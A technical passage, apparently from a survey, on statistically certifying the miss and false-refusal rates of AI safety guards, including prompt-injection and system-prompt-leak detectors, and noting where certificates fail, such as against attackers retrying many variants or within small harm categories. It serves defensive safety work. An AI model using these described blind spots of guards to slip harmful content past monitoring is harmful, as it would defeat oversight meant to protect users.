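An operator who wants a statement about the one threshold that goes live needs a high-confidence guarantee, the kind with a δ. Bates and colleagues call the result a risk-controlling prediction set. (Their method, like most conformal methods, usually outputs sets of possible answers. For a guard the only output is flag or allow.)

For any fixed λ, the method needs an upper confidence bound on the average loss, which is a number that falls below the true average loss with probability at most δ. The operator computes this bound at every threshold and picks the highest λ for which the bound is below α at λ and at every lower threshold.

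Checking hundreds of thresholds requires no correction for multiple tests, because the loss never falls as the threshold rises. Let λ* be the highest threshold whose true average loss is at most α, and assume that the average loss changes continuously, so that it equals α exactly at λ*. If the operator picks a threshold above λ*, the bound at λ* must have been below α, because the rule requires this at every lower threshold. But the true loss at λ* is α, so the bound there was wrong, which happens with probability at most δ however many thresholds the operator checks. The theorem assumes that the calibration texts are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than the exchangeability that conformal risk control requires.

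#### Four ways of computing the bound

For yes-or-no losses, the best choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Given m misses among n harmful texts, it is the missed-harm rate at which m or fewer misses would occur with probability exactly δ. With n = 500 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 4.9% for 18 misses and 5.1% for 19. *COIN* (2025), a paper on when a language model should answer a question or decline, proves that the bound is valid and uses it to limit the share of wrong answers.

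Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound that works for any loss between 0 and 1. It adds √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) to the observed average loss. With n = 500 and δ = 0.1, it adds 4.8 percentage points, whatever the observed rate. Bates and colleagues include it only as an illustration and recommend tighter bounds.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound takes the smaller of two probabilities, one from a sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality and one from an inequality by Vidmantas Bentkus. Bentkus's inequality is the binomial formula multiplied by e, about 2.72, so that it also covers graded losses. A yes-or-no loss doesn't need the extra factor, and both Bates and colleagues and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) recommend the binomial formula without it in that case.

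For graded losses such as severity weights, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, which accounts for how much the losses vary. It works like a series of bets. To test whether the average loss could be as high as R, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets, text after text, that the losses will be below R. If the average really is R, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. If it does exceed 1/δ, the operator can rule out R. In tests by Bates and colleagues with a million simulated samples per setting, this bound was the tightest for every graded loss tested and did about as well as Hoeffding–Bentkus for yes-or-no losses.

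In the same tests, the textbook upper bound based on the bell curve often fell below the true average, especially when errors were rare. For example, if a guard misses none of 100 harmful texts, the observed rate and spread are both zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero.

#### The order-statistic rule

For a single yes-or-no error the operator can skip the bounds and go straight to a rank. Tong and colleagues derived the rule for what statisticians call Neyman–Pearson classification, in which one kind of error has a strict limit and the other should be as low as possible. If λ is the k-th lowest of n harmful scores, then

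P( M(λ) > α ) = P( k − 1 or fewer successes in n trials with success probability α ).

The operator picks the largest k for which the right-hand side is at most δ. This is the binomial calculation that gave 47% for the conformal threshold, but here the operator chooses k to keep the result small. This rule gives the same threshold as scanning with the Clopper–Pearson bound. Tong and colleagues developed it because earlier methods either needed larger samples than most applications have or worked only with particular classifiers and could be too cautious. Their rule applies to any classifier that produces a score.

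The table compares the rules when there are 500 harmful calibration texts and the limit is 5%. The last column gives the probability, calculated with the binomial formula, that the chosen threshold misses more than 5% of harmful traffic.

| Rule | Calibration misses allowed (of 500) | Chance that the true rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to exactly 5% | 25 | 55% |
| Conformal threshold (average guarantee) | 24 | 47% |
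| Order statistic or Clopper–Pearson, δ = 0.1 | 18 | 8.6% |
| Order statistic or Clopper–Pearson, δ = 0.05 | 16 | 3.4% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus, δ = 0.1 | 16 | 3.4% |
| Simple Hoeffding, δ = 0.1 | 1 | practically zero |

Moving from the average guarantee to 90% confidence allows six fewer misses, so λ drops from the 25th-lowest score to the 19th-lowest. The number of added false refusals depends on how many harmless texts score between those two points. The simple Hoeffding bound sets λ at the second-lowest score, so an operator who uses it would probably conclude that high confidence requires too many false refusals, when the problem is that the bound is loose.

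Angelopoulos and colleagues argue for using the average guarantee where it is sufficient. It uses data more efficiently, because its safety margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while that of a high-confidence bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the example with 500 texts, the margin below the 5% limit is 0.2 percentage points for the average guarantee and 1.4 for the high-confidence guarantee. With 5,000 texts, the average guarantee allows 249 misses and the high-confidence guarantee 229, so the margins are about 0.02 and 0.4 points. They also point out that people without statistical training find it hard to interpret a guarantee with two parameters.

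For a guard that one team calibrates once and then applies to millions of prompts, the high-confidence guarantee still seems the better choice. It requires only a modest extra margin at realistic sample sizes, and it applies to the specific threshold in use. An unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that misses the risk target, and the operator can't tell from the set that this has happened.

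### How many harmful examples a strict limit needs

The most cautious threshold that still depends on the data is the lowest calibration score, which misses no calibration text at all. If that threshold doesn't give enough confidence, no higher one will. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), a paper on the sample sizes that such classifiers need, makes this point, and the minimum sample size follows from it. The lowest of n scores lies above q only if none of the n texts falls in the lowest α of harmful traffic, which has probability (1 − α)^n. The operator needs

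(1 − α)^n ≤ δ.

For δ = 0.05 the answer is close to 3/α, which statisticians know as the rule of three.

| Limit on missed harm | Average guarantee | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The figures are numbers of harmful texts. If 1% of traffic is harmful, finding 299 harmful texts requires reading about 30,000 randomly chosen prompts, and finding 2,995 requires reading about 300,000. An operator can raise the share of harmful texts in the sample, for instance by labelling mainly prompts that look suspicious, but then the calibration texts no longer come from the same distribution as the harmful traffic.

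The average guarantee needs about a third as many harmful calibration texts as the high-confidence guarantee, but it is weaker. With 99 harmful texts and a 1% limit on missed harm, setting the threshold at the lowest score meets the average guarantee, yet the true missed-harm rate is above 1% for 37% of calibration sets.

These minimum sizes assume that the threshold misses no calibration texts. To tolerate one miss at a 1% limit and δ = 0.05, the operator needs 473 harmful texts, not 299. Bates and colleagues suggest collecting enough data for the upper bound to lie within 10% of the true rate, since more data beyond that point hardly improves the threshold. In their simulations, this took about 1,000 examples for a 10% limit, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.05 adds about 30% to the minimum sizes in the table, while lowering the limit from 1% to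 0.1% multiplies them by ten.

### Rare and severe outputs

The average loss can be low even when some responses are severely harmful. If one response in a thousand has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the average loss is 0.001. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore bounds the high-loss tail of the distribution instead. Its main measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. CVaR at level 0.9 is the average loss over the worst 10% of cases. In the example, CVaR is 0.01 at level 0.9, ten times the average loss, and 1 at level 0.999.

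In their method, a language model produces a set of candidate responses to each prompt, and an automatic scorer rates each one for toxicity. The system keeps the candidates that score below λ. The loss for the prompt is the worst human rating among the candidates it keeps, or zero if it keeps none and declines to answer. Raising λ can only add candidates, so the loss never falls as λ rises, and the rule of Bates and colleagues applies once there is an upper confidence bound on the CVaR. The bound covers the worst candidate kept, so the system may return any of them.

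To get that bound, Chen and colleagues sort the losses, take a weighted average of the highest ones and add a margin based on the normal distribution. They say their framework gives finite-sample guarantees, but the main theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many calibration prompts. It also assumes that the losses vary continuously, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that gives every refusal a loss of exactly zero. They compare their bound with two older techniques that do hold at finite sample sizes. Those techniques are more cautious than necessary for bounding one measure, because they put a confidence band around the whole distribution of losses.

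The experiment used 10,000 prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic text, and Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, wrote 40 responses to each. Of these prompts, 60% were used to set λ and the rest for testing, with target CVaRs between 0.15 and 0.35 and δ = 0.05. All three techniques kept the measured CVaR under the target. The new one came closest to it and so needed the fewest attempts per acceptable answer. The number of attempts fell further when the scorer agreed better with the "human" ratings.

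However, the "human" ratings in this test came from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, and the scorer was a version of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on a skewed sample. The experiment shows that the calibration works when the scorer disagrees with the ratings, but it provides little evidence about how real raters, who also disagree with each other, would behave.

CVaR also does not get around the shortage of severe examples. The highest level they tested was 0.9, which still averages the losses on the worst tenth of all prompts. If a catastrophic response occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a calibration set of 6,000 prompts, the size they used, has a 55% chance of containing none. In that case, no weighting of the observed losses will reveal the risk.

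An operator with an average guarantee can limit the tail more crudely. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat "the loss is above a" as a yes-or-no loss and bound how often it happens. This limits the frequency of severe misses, but not how far the loss exceeds a. They leave open whether a CVaR can have an average guarantee.

### Limits that more data cannot remove

The sample sizes above tell an operator how much data a limit needs, but some limits are out of reach with any amount of data. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies systems that either release a language model's answer or abstain, and that promise an average loss of at most α among the released answers. (Kotte's guarantees come with a δ, so in the terms used here they are high-confidence guarantees.) Let μ be the average loss if the system releases everything, and M the largest possible loss.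 If μ is above α, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (M − α)

of all inputs. The proof takes one step. If the system releases a share p of its answers, the released ones contribute at most αp to the total and the withheld ones at most M(1 − p). Together they must add up to μ, which limits p. No better bound or larger calibration set changes this, because the argument involves no sampling at all.

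Kotte admits that the algebra is elementary and presents the result as a check to run before calibration. In a test on finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text, a 72-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 0.24, so a limit of 0.10 requires it to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model with a loss of 0.42 must abstain on at least 35.6%.

For a guard, releasing an answer corresponds to letting a text through, and the loss is 1 if that text is harmful, so without a guard μ is the harmful share of traffic. If 1% of traffic is harmful and the operator promises that at most 0.1% of what gets through is harmful, the guard must block at least 0.9% of traffic, and more if it also blocks harmless texts. If half the prompts are attacks, a promise of at most 5% requires blocking at least 47% of them all, harmful and harmless together. If only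 1% of traffic is harmful, the same 5% promise holds without a guard.

Kotte's experiments suggest that the floor matters in practice, at least for the tasks tested, none of which involved guard models. They covered six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets of name extraction, question answering, classification and data formatting. On seven of the datasets, the average loss was between 0.33 and 0.80. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, Hoeffding's bound certified 51, a bound that uses the observed variance certified 72, and a betting bound of the kind described above certified 80. In the main run, no certified combination went over its limit on test data. Better bounds helped, especially when calibration data was scarce, but even the betting bound left about nine in ten combinations uncertified.

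Kotte also proves that if traffic can change in any way and the system learns its loss only on the answers it releases, no procedure that ever releases anything can guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the average loss of its released answers stays under α at all times. This guarantee becomes possible if the system also receives feedback on the answers it withheld. For a guard, that would mean labelling blocked texts as well as the ones that got through.

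## Choosing among many guard settings with learn-then-test

The methods so far compute one threshold for one guard. An operator also has to choose the guard, the wording of its instruction, the rule for combining token scores and perhaps a separate threshold for each kind of harm. Most operators would try many combinations on the same labelled data and keep the best one, which invalidates the certificate even if each test is valid on its own.

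### Why the best of twenty settings has no certificate

Suppose an operator has 20 settings that all miss slightly more than 5% of harmful texts, so none should be certified at 5%. The operator tests each one on the same 500 harmful texts and accepts any setting with at most 18 misses, which is the high-confidence rule for δ = 0.1. A setting with a true miss rate of 5% passes 8.6% of the time. If the settings' results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be above 80%, and the operator would then deploy it. Settings that share a model tend to miss the same texts, so the real chance is lower, but the operator can't tell how much lower.

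Scanning hundreds of thresholds on one guard needed no correction because a higher threshold misses everything that a lower one misses. Twenty instructions have no such order. One may miss attacks written in French and another may miss attacks hidden in code, so testing each one adds a separate chance of accepting an unsafe setting. Pairs of thresholds also lack an order, since raising the threshold for violence while lowering the one for self-harm makes the guard neither more nor less cautious overall.

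Reusing the calibration data can do more damage than giving a guard extra chances to pass by luck. An operator might show a language model every calibration text that the guard missed and ask for a better instruction. The model could paste those texts into the instruction with an order to block them. The new guard would then miss nothing in the calibration set but be no better on next month's traffic. Correcting for two tests instead of one would not help, because the second instruction was written using the calibration texts.

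### Testing every setting

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice into a series of statistical tests, one for each setting. A setting λ_j can be a threshold, a pair of thresholds, an instruction or a whole guard model, and R(λ_j) is its true average loss, such as its missed-harm rate.

1. List the settings λ_1, …, λ_N before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, start from the null hypothesis that it is unsafe, R(λ_j) > α.
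3. Compute a p-value p_j for each setting, which is small when the calibration data contradict the null hypothesis. If setting j misses m_j of n harmful texts, p_j is the probability of m_j or fewer misses when the true rate is exactly α.
4. Keep the settings whose p-values survive a correction for multiple tests. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps setting j if p_j ≤ δ/N.
5. Deploy any setting that passed, or none if the list is empty.

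Each p-value here is for a guard setting, not for a single text as in earlier sections. The calibration texts must be independent draws from one distribution, as for the other high-confidence guarantees. For graded losses, the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula gives the p-values.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting on the passing list has risk at most α. With the Bonferroni correction, this holds because an unsafe setting gets a p-value of δ/N or less, and so passes, with probability at most δ/N. There are at most N unsafe settings, so the chance that any of them passes is at most δ, however strongly their errors depend on each other. Because the guarantee covers the whole list at once, the operator can pick from the list by any criterion, including the false-refusal rate measured on the same data.

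The minimum number of harmful texts grows slowly with the number of settings. For a 5% limit and δ = 0.1, it rises from 45 for one setting to 104 for 20 settings and 180 for 1,000.

Fixed-sequence testing doesn't have to divide δ among the settings. The operator orders the settings without looking at the calibration data, tests them one after another at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe setting can get onto the list only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The scan over thresholds is the same procedure, starting from the most cautious threshold. The loss doesn't have to be monotone, but a poor order can stop the procedure before it reaches settings that would pass. For example, suppose the loss adds 1 for a missed harmful text and 0.2 for a false refusal. At the most cautious threshold the guard flags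 everything, so if the limit is below the loss from the false refusals, the first test will probably fail and the scan will end without approving any threshold.

When the operator doesn't know where the good settings are, they can start at several points and divide δ among them, or learn a testing order from a separate part of the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that spreads δ over a graph of settings and, when a setting passes its test, moves its share to its neighbours. In their image experiments, fixed-sequence testing found much better settings than the Bonferroni correction. A bound that holds for all thresholds at once did badly because it guarantees more than the operator needs.

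### An example with 20 settings

In a made-up case, an operator compares 20 instructions for a guard on 500 harmful texts, with a 5% limit on missed harm and δ = 0.1. The Bonferroni level is 0.1/20 = 0.005.

| Setting | Misses (of 500) | p-value | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | below 0.0001 | 31% |
| B | 9 | 0.0002 | 22% |
| C | 11 | 0.0011 | 14% |
| D | 12 | 0.0026 | 17% |
| E | 13 | 0.0055 | 11% |
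| F | 17 | 0.056 | 8% |
| G | 22 | 0.31 | 6% |
| the other 13 | 26 or more | above 0.5 | 2–7% |

The Bonferroni correction reduces the number of misses allowed from 18 to 12. Settings A to D pass, and E narrowly fails. The operator deploys C, which refuses 14% of harmless texts.

Suppose the operator ranked the instructions beforehand on separate development data, from most to least cautious, in the order A, B, D, C, E, F, G and then the rest. Fixed-sequence testing compares each p-value with 0.1 in that order and stops at the first failure. The first six pass and G fails, so the operator deploys F, which has a false-refusal rate of 8%. If the operator had wrongly ranked G third, the test would have stopped there, and with only A and B to choose from, the operator would be refusing 22% of harmless texts.

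An operator who tested all 20 settings at level 0.1, without a fixed order or a multiple-testing correction, would also have chosen F. But that choice would have no certificate, because the procedure picks an unsafe setting far more than 10% of the time in cases like the one above.

### Certified system prompts

If a guard answers only yes or no, the operator can adjust only its system prompt. Jawad and colleagues use learn-then-test to choose that prompt. They limit the share of attacks the guard misses, then look for the prompt that lets the most harmless inputs through.

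They used four datasets covering three tasks. BIPIA contains documents, some of which hide a prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override the application's instructions. Deepset mixes users' own injection and jailbreak attempts with ordinary requests. The third, which they built partly with automated attack software, contains replies that leak a confidential system prompt. The fourth uses replies from the BeaverTails dataset that disclose private information. They used 20% of each set to write prompts, 60% for certification and 20% for testing. The certification parts held 903 violations for BIPIA, 149 for Deepset, 140 for the system prompt leaks and 889 for BeaverTails. They set δ at 0.10 throughout.

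#### A fixed pool of prompts

The first method, CPS, draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer, on each. This produces 20 prompts without using the certification data. CPS then computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate at the Bonferroni level 0.005, keeps the prompts whose bound is below the limit, and deploys the one that lets through the most harmless certification examples.

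Jawad and colleagues also prove that the chosen prompt is nearly as good on harmless inputs as the best certified one, but this part of the guarantee is weak at their sample sizes. With 20 prompts and a further 10% chance of failure allowed, it places the chosen prompt within 12 percentage points of the best certified one using BIPIA's 897 harmless examples, and within 22 points using Deepset's 248.

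#### An adaptive search

A fixed pool may not contain a good enough prompt, so the second method, CRISP, generates new prompts based on earlier test results. In each of 20 rounds, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to let more harmless inputs through, and rewrites the safest uncertified prompt to block more attacks. The examples given to the model come only from the training data, but the test results come from the certification data. Each new prompt therefore depends on the certification data, and the Bonferroni argument fails.

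CRISP therefore limits what each test reveals, with a technique known as a reusable holdout. Each new prompt goes through up to three steps:

1. CRISP computes an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training data. If this is above the limit, it rejects the prompt without touching the certification data.
2. Otherwise, it computes the same bound on the certification attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, CRISP reports the training bound, and the search learns only that the check succeeded.
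3. If the check fails, CRISP reports a coarsely rounded certification result plus a safety margin and charges the failure to an error budget.

The proof relies on each check having only a small number of possible answers. In principle, one could write out in advance the whole tree of prompts that the search might produce. The certification data determine only which branch the search follows, not the tree itself, so a correction over all the branches is valid. The error levels on the tree add up to at most δ.

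This protection limits the number of checks when data are scarce. Deepset's training part has 58 attacks, and at a 10% limit the formula for the error levels allows at most four checks. After that, CRISP rejects even a prompt that misses none of the 58.

#### Results

For the two injection datasets, Jawad and colleagues tried two judge models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini, and three limits. Each cell gives the share of test attacks missed, then the share of harmless test inputs passed. "None" means the method certified no prompt.

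| Judge | Dataset | Limit | Fixed pool (CPS) | Adaptive search (CRISP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | BIPIA | 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | BIPIA | 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | BIPIA | 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | Deepset | 10% | none | 2% / 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | Deepset | 20% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | Deepset | 30% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
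| GPT-5.4 mini | BIPIA | 10% | none | 1% / 78% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BIPIA | 20% | none | 14% / 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BIPIA | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Deepset | 10% | none | 4% / 94% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Deepset | 20% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Deepset | 30% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

Every certified prompt stayed under its limit on the test data. GEPA on its own, with no limit on missed attacks, passed 95% of harmless BIPIA documents with GPT-5.4 mini but missed 40% of the attacks. On the two tasks that screen replies, the researchers tried only a 30% limit, and both methods met it. CPS missed 21% of the prompt leaks and 15% of the privacy violations, while CRISP missed 8% of the leaks and 22% of the violations.

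The fixed pool certified nothing in four of the twelve settings, probably because there were too few certification attacks or because the prompts were too weak. Deepset has only 149 certification attacks, so at a 10% limit a prompt could miss at most 5 of them (3.4%) and still be certified. With GPT-4o mini, one prompt in the pool missed 5% of the test attacks, so it may well have met the limit, but the certification set was too small to show it. BIPIA has 903 certification attacks, so at a 20% limit a prompt could miss about 16% of them and still be certified. With GPT-5.4 mini, no prompt in the pool did that well. The prompt that CPS certified at the 30% limit missed 17% of the test attacks, so a larger certification set might have certified it at 20% too. At a 10% limit, more data would almost certainly not have helped, and the pool needed better prompts.

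CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve settings, but it isn't always the better method. With GPT-4o mini on BIPIA at a 10% limit, it missed 2% of attacks and passed 58% of harmless documents, while the fixed pool used more of the allowed risk and passed 84%. CRISP was also cautious when Jawad and colleagues redrew the BIPIA split 50 times and reran it with GPT-4o mini. At a 20% limit, it certified a prompt in 49 runs, all of which stayed under the limit on test data, and the average missed-attack rate was 9%. The guarantee requires success in 90% of runs, so CRISP is more cautious than it needs to be and loses some usefulness as a result.

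Limits of 10% to 30% are loose for a safety filter. With 20 prompts in the pool, a prompt could miss at most one of BIPIA's 903 attacks under a 1% limit. The certificate also does not apply to an attacker who retries an attack in many variants.

### Limiting both errors at once

Jawad and colleagues leave open how to limit false refusals as well. Learn-then-test can do this by changing the null hypothesis for each setting to "at least one of the two rates is above its limit". The operator computes one p-value from the harmful texts and one from the harmless texts, and uses the larger. If the missed-harm rate is too high, the p-value from the harmful texts is rarely small, so the larger of the two is rarely small either. The same reasoning applies to the false-refusal rate, so the larger p-value is valid whichever limit the setting breaks. Each setting still counts as one test in the correction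 for multiple tests.

In the example with 20 instructions, suppose the operator also wants to refuse at most 10% of harmless texts and measured the false-refusal rates on 2,000 of them. The Bonferroni correction now certifies nothing, because A to D refuse too many harmless texts to pass and the rest miss too many harmful ones. Fixed-sequence testing in the old order fails at the first step, since A, the most cautious instruction, has a false-refusal rate of 31%. If the operator had chosen to start with F based on development data, the test would certify F, whose p-values are 0.056 for misses and about 0.001 for false refusals.

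Angelopoulos and colleagues tested joint limits on an image classifier that rejects pictures unlike its training data and gives a set of possible labels for the rest. They allowed it to reject at most 5% of ordinary pictures and to leave out the right label for at most 1% of the accepted ones. With 8,000 calibration pictures and δ = 0.1, the version of learn-then-test that passes δ from setting to setting broke a limit in 10% of 1,000 random splits, the most that δ allows. The classifier also rejected more than 99% of the pictures unlike the training data, but these are much easier to tell from ordinary pictures than harmful prompts are from harmless ones.

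#### When no threshold can meet both limits

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows whether a guard can meet both limits. For every threshold, it plots the share of harmful texts caught, 1 − M(λ), against the share of harmless texts flagged, F(λ). With both limits at 5%, a suitable threshold exists only if the curve enters the box in the top left corner where the guard catches at least 95% of harmful texts and flags at most 5% of harmless ones. The curve never falls from left to right, so checking its height at a false-refusal rate of 5% is enough.

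The guard in the first section's example caught 90% of harmful prompts at that point, so none of its thresholds meets both limits. It could meet limits of 10% on missed harm and 5% on false refusals, but with no room for sampling error. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of the same width, a guard must rank a random harmful text above a random harmless one 99% of the time to get both errors down to 5%. At 97%, it can only get both down to about 9%.

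No calibration method can change this, because the curve is a property of the guard. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, note that even someone who knew both distributions exactly might be unable to meet both limits if every case needs a decision.

#### Reading an empty answer

When learn-then-test certifies nothing, either no setting on the list is good enough or there is too little data to prove that one is. The measured rates usually show which case applies. If every setting is far over one of the limits, the operator needs a better guard or looser limits. If a setting misses 4% of harmful texts against a limit of 5%, more labels may be enough to certify it. With 20 settings, δ = 0.1 and the Bonferroni correction, that setting would need about 3,000 harmful texts to pass.

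With the Bonferroni correction, an operator can then loosen the limit and test again on the same data. The Clopper–Pearson bounds at level δ/N hold for all N settings at once, whatever the limit, so the operator can pick the setting with the lowest bound and use that bound as the new limit. In a fixed-sequence test, the operator has to choose the limit beforehand because it determines where the test stops.

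### Letting the guard abstain

If no single threshold meets both limits, the guard can abstain between two thresholds, but the prompts it abstains on then need review. In the first section's example, with 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless prompts, suppose the guard allows everything scoring below 0.4 and blocks everything scoring 0.9 or higher. It misses 2 harmful prompts (2%) and wrongly blocks 99 harmless ones (1%), compared with 10% and 5% for the single threshold at 0.7.

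The remaining 38 harmful and 1,881 harmless prompts go to reviewers. That is 19% of all traffic, and only one in fifty of these prompts is harmful. At half a minute each, reviewing them takes 16 hours for every 10,000 prompts of traffic. The certificate covers only what the guard decides on its own, so it doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly allow 10% of the harmful prompts they see, the system as a whole misses almost 6% of harmful prompts instead of 2%.

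An operator can also choose between two denominators for the error rates. The rates above are shares of all harmful or all harmless prompts. Rava and Gang instead limit selective error rates, which count only the prompts that the guard decides, because a guard that rarely decides makes few errors as a share of all texts, even if most of its decisions are wrong. The guard here decided 62 of the 100 harmful prompts and got 2 wrong, so its selective missed-harm rate is 3.2%. For someone worried about harmful content reaching users, the share of all harmful texts seems to me more natural, as long as reviewers check the texts the guard leaves undecided. The selective rate is more useful for judging the accuracy of the automatic decisions.

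Selective rates are harder to certify because moving either threshold changes the number of decided texts as well as the number of errors. The misses are therefore no longer nested, and each pair of thresholds is a separate setting. Learn-then-test can handle the pairs with a multiple-testing correction. Rava and Gang avoid the correction with an argument like the one for a single threshold. For each class, they compare all pairs with one imaginary sequence of coin flips whose chance of an error equals the limit. If any pair that breaks the limit passes its check, the sequence must have crossed a critical level, and they compute the probability of a crossing exactly. They then merge the passing pairs into a single rule that decides a text whenever any of them would.

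They compared this with two versions of learn-then-test. One uses the training data to learn an order for fixed-sequence testing. The other uses Holm's correction, a refinement of Bonferroni that tests the smallest p-value at δ/N, the next at δ/(N − 1) and so on. They set δ at 0.05. The table gives the average share of cases left undecided.

| Test | Limit on both errors | Rava and Gang | Fixed sequence | Holm |
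|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, 2 standard deviations apart | 10% | 42.2% | 42.6% | 69.2% |
| Bell curves, 3 standard deviations apart | 10% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Two adjoining rings, few data | 10% | 20.1% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 20% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 25% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 30% | 35.5% | 42.8% | 40.9% |

In the first row, even a rule based on full knowledge of both distributions would leave 19.4% undecided, so the overlap between the classes accounts for a little under half of the new method's 42.2%. The rest comes from an imperfect score and the caution needed with 500 calibration examples per class. The rings show how much a learned order can hurt performance when the training data are misleading, since fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure and never reaches the good pairs later in the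 order.

The COMPAS rows come from records of 6,172 people in Florida, and the score predicts who will reoffend within two years. The score separates the classes poorly. At a 20% limit, the method left everyone undecided in 570 of 1,000 random splits. A guard with a comparable score would send nearly all its traffic to reviewers. Rava and Gang did not test any guard models.

Both simulations also tested a method that picks the thresholds whose measured errors just meet the limits. It left fewer cases undecided, but it broke at least one limit in 36% to 77% of runs, while the certified methods did so in less than 1%. *SCOPE* (2026) describes the same danger for language models that judge which of two answers is better and abstain when unsure.

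Learn-then-test can also limit the abstention rate, because taking the largest p-value works for any number of limits. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example from the MAPIE software library, controls both the abstention rate and the precision of a language model that looks for made-up answers. MAPIE's *How to control LLM risks?* suggests the same techniques for filters that censor undesired content. Precision depends on the base rate of harmful texts, so a precision certificate for a guard would hold only if that rate were the same in the calibration set as in the traffic.

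### Passing undecided cases to a second model

The reviewer can also be another model. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) pairs a Primary model, which is helpful or cheap, with a more cautious Guardian, which may be a model or a person. The Primary scores every candidate answer, and the system keeps those within a certain margin of the best score. If only one answer remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the remaining answers. A wider margin sends more cases to the Guardian.

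Conformal risk control sets the margin. The loss is the gap between the best of all the answers and the best one kept, as scored by the Guardian. This loss never grows as the margin widens, so the theorem applies and bounds the expected loss, with no δ. The loss excludes harm that the Guardian does not detect.

In the safety experiment, Overman and Bayati used 3,552 prompts, each with two replies, where human annotators had judged the more helpful reply less safe. GPT-4.1 was the Primary and was told to rate helpfulness and ignore safety. The Guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity label, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each of 30 trials used 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for evaluation. The loss was the chosen reply's severity minus the safer reply's severity, and the Primary alone had an average loss of 0.68.

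| Limit on average excess severity | Measured | Share passed to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 19.0% |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 51.8% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 71.7% |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 82.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 91.8% |

The average loss met every limit, but at 0.10 the Guardian handled almost everything. Random routing would have sent it fewer cases. Since the Guardian's own loss is zero, giving it a random 88% of prompts would also have cut the average from 0.68 to 0.08. The Primary is most confident when one reply is clearly more helpful, and in these data that reply is usually the more harmful one, so the system left the worst cases with the Primary and sent the milder ones to the Guardian. At the same average severity, Overman and Bayati's method did choose the reply that annotators found more helpful up to 3.7 percentage points more often than random routing. A guard operator who wants to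 save reviewers' time needs to base abstention on a score that tracks harm.

The system also sends fewer cases to the Guardian when the Primary is better. A second experiment used multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with the full GPT-4.1 as the Guardian, and allowed accuracy to fall at most five percentage points below the Guardian's. With GPT-4.1 nano as the Primary, which answered 56% of the questions correctly on its own, the system sent 79% of all questions to the Guardian. With GPT-4.1 mini, which answered 77% correctly, it sent 24%.

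## Harm categories, subgroups and wrong labels

The missed-harm rates certified so far are averages over all harmful content. A guard can meet a limit on that average and still let through half of the harmful texts in one category or language, or from one group of users.

### What an overall rate can hide

Suppose a guard sees 10,000 harmful texts in a month, and 400 of them (4%) try to recruit people into extremist groups.

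| | Harmful texts | Missed | Missed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist recruitment | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Everything else | 9,600 | 300 | 3.1% |
| All harmful content | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

A certificate that the guard misses at most 5% of harmful texts is true here, but it would also be true if the guard missed all 400 recruitment texts and up to 100 others. If a group makes up a share p of harmful content, an overall limit of α allows a missed-harm rate of up to α/p within the group. When p is at or below α, the guard could miss every harmful text in the group and still meet the overall limit.

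Statisticians call the overall guarantee marginal. A marginal guarantee on false refusals can hold even when the guard flags much of the harmless text written in one dialect, if few users write in that dialect.

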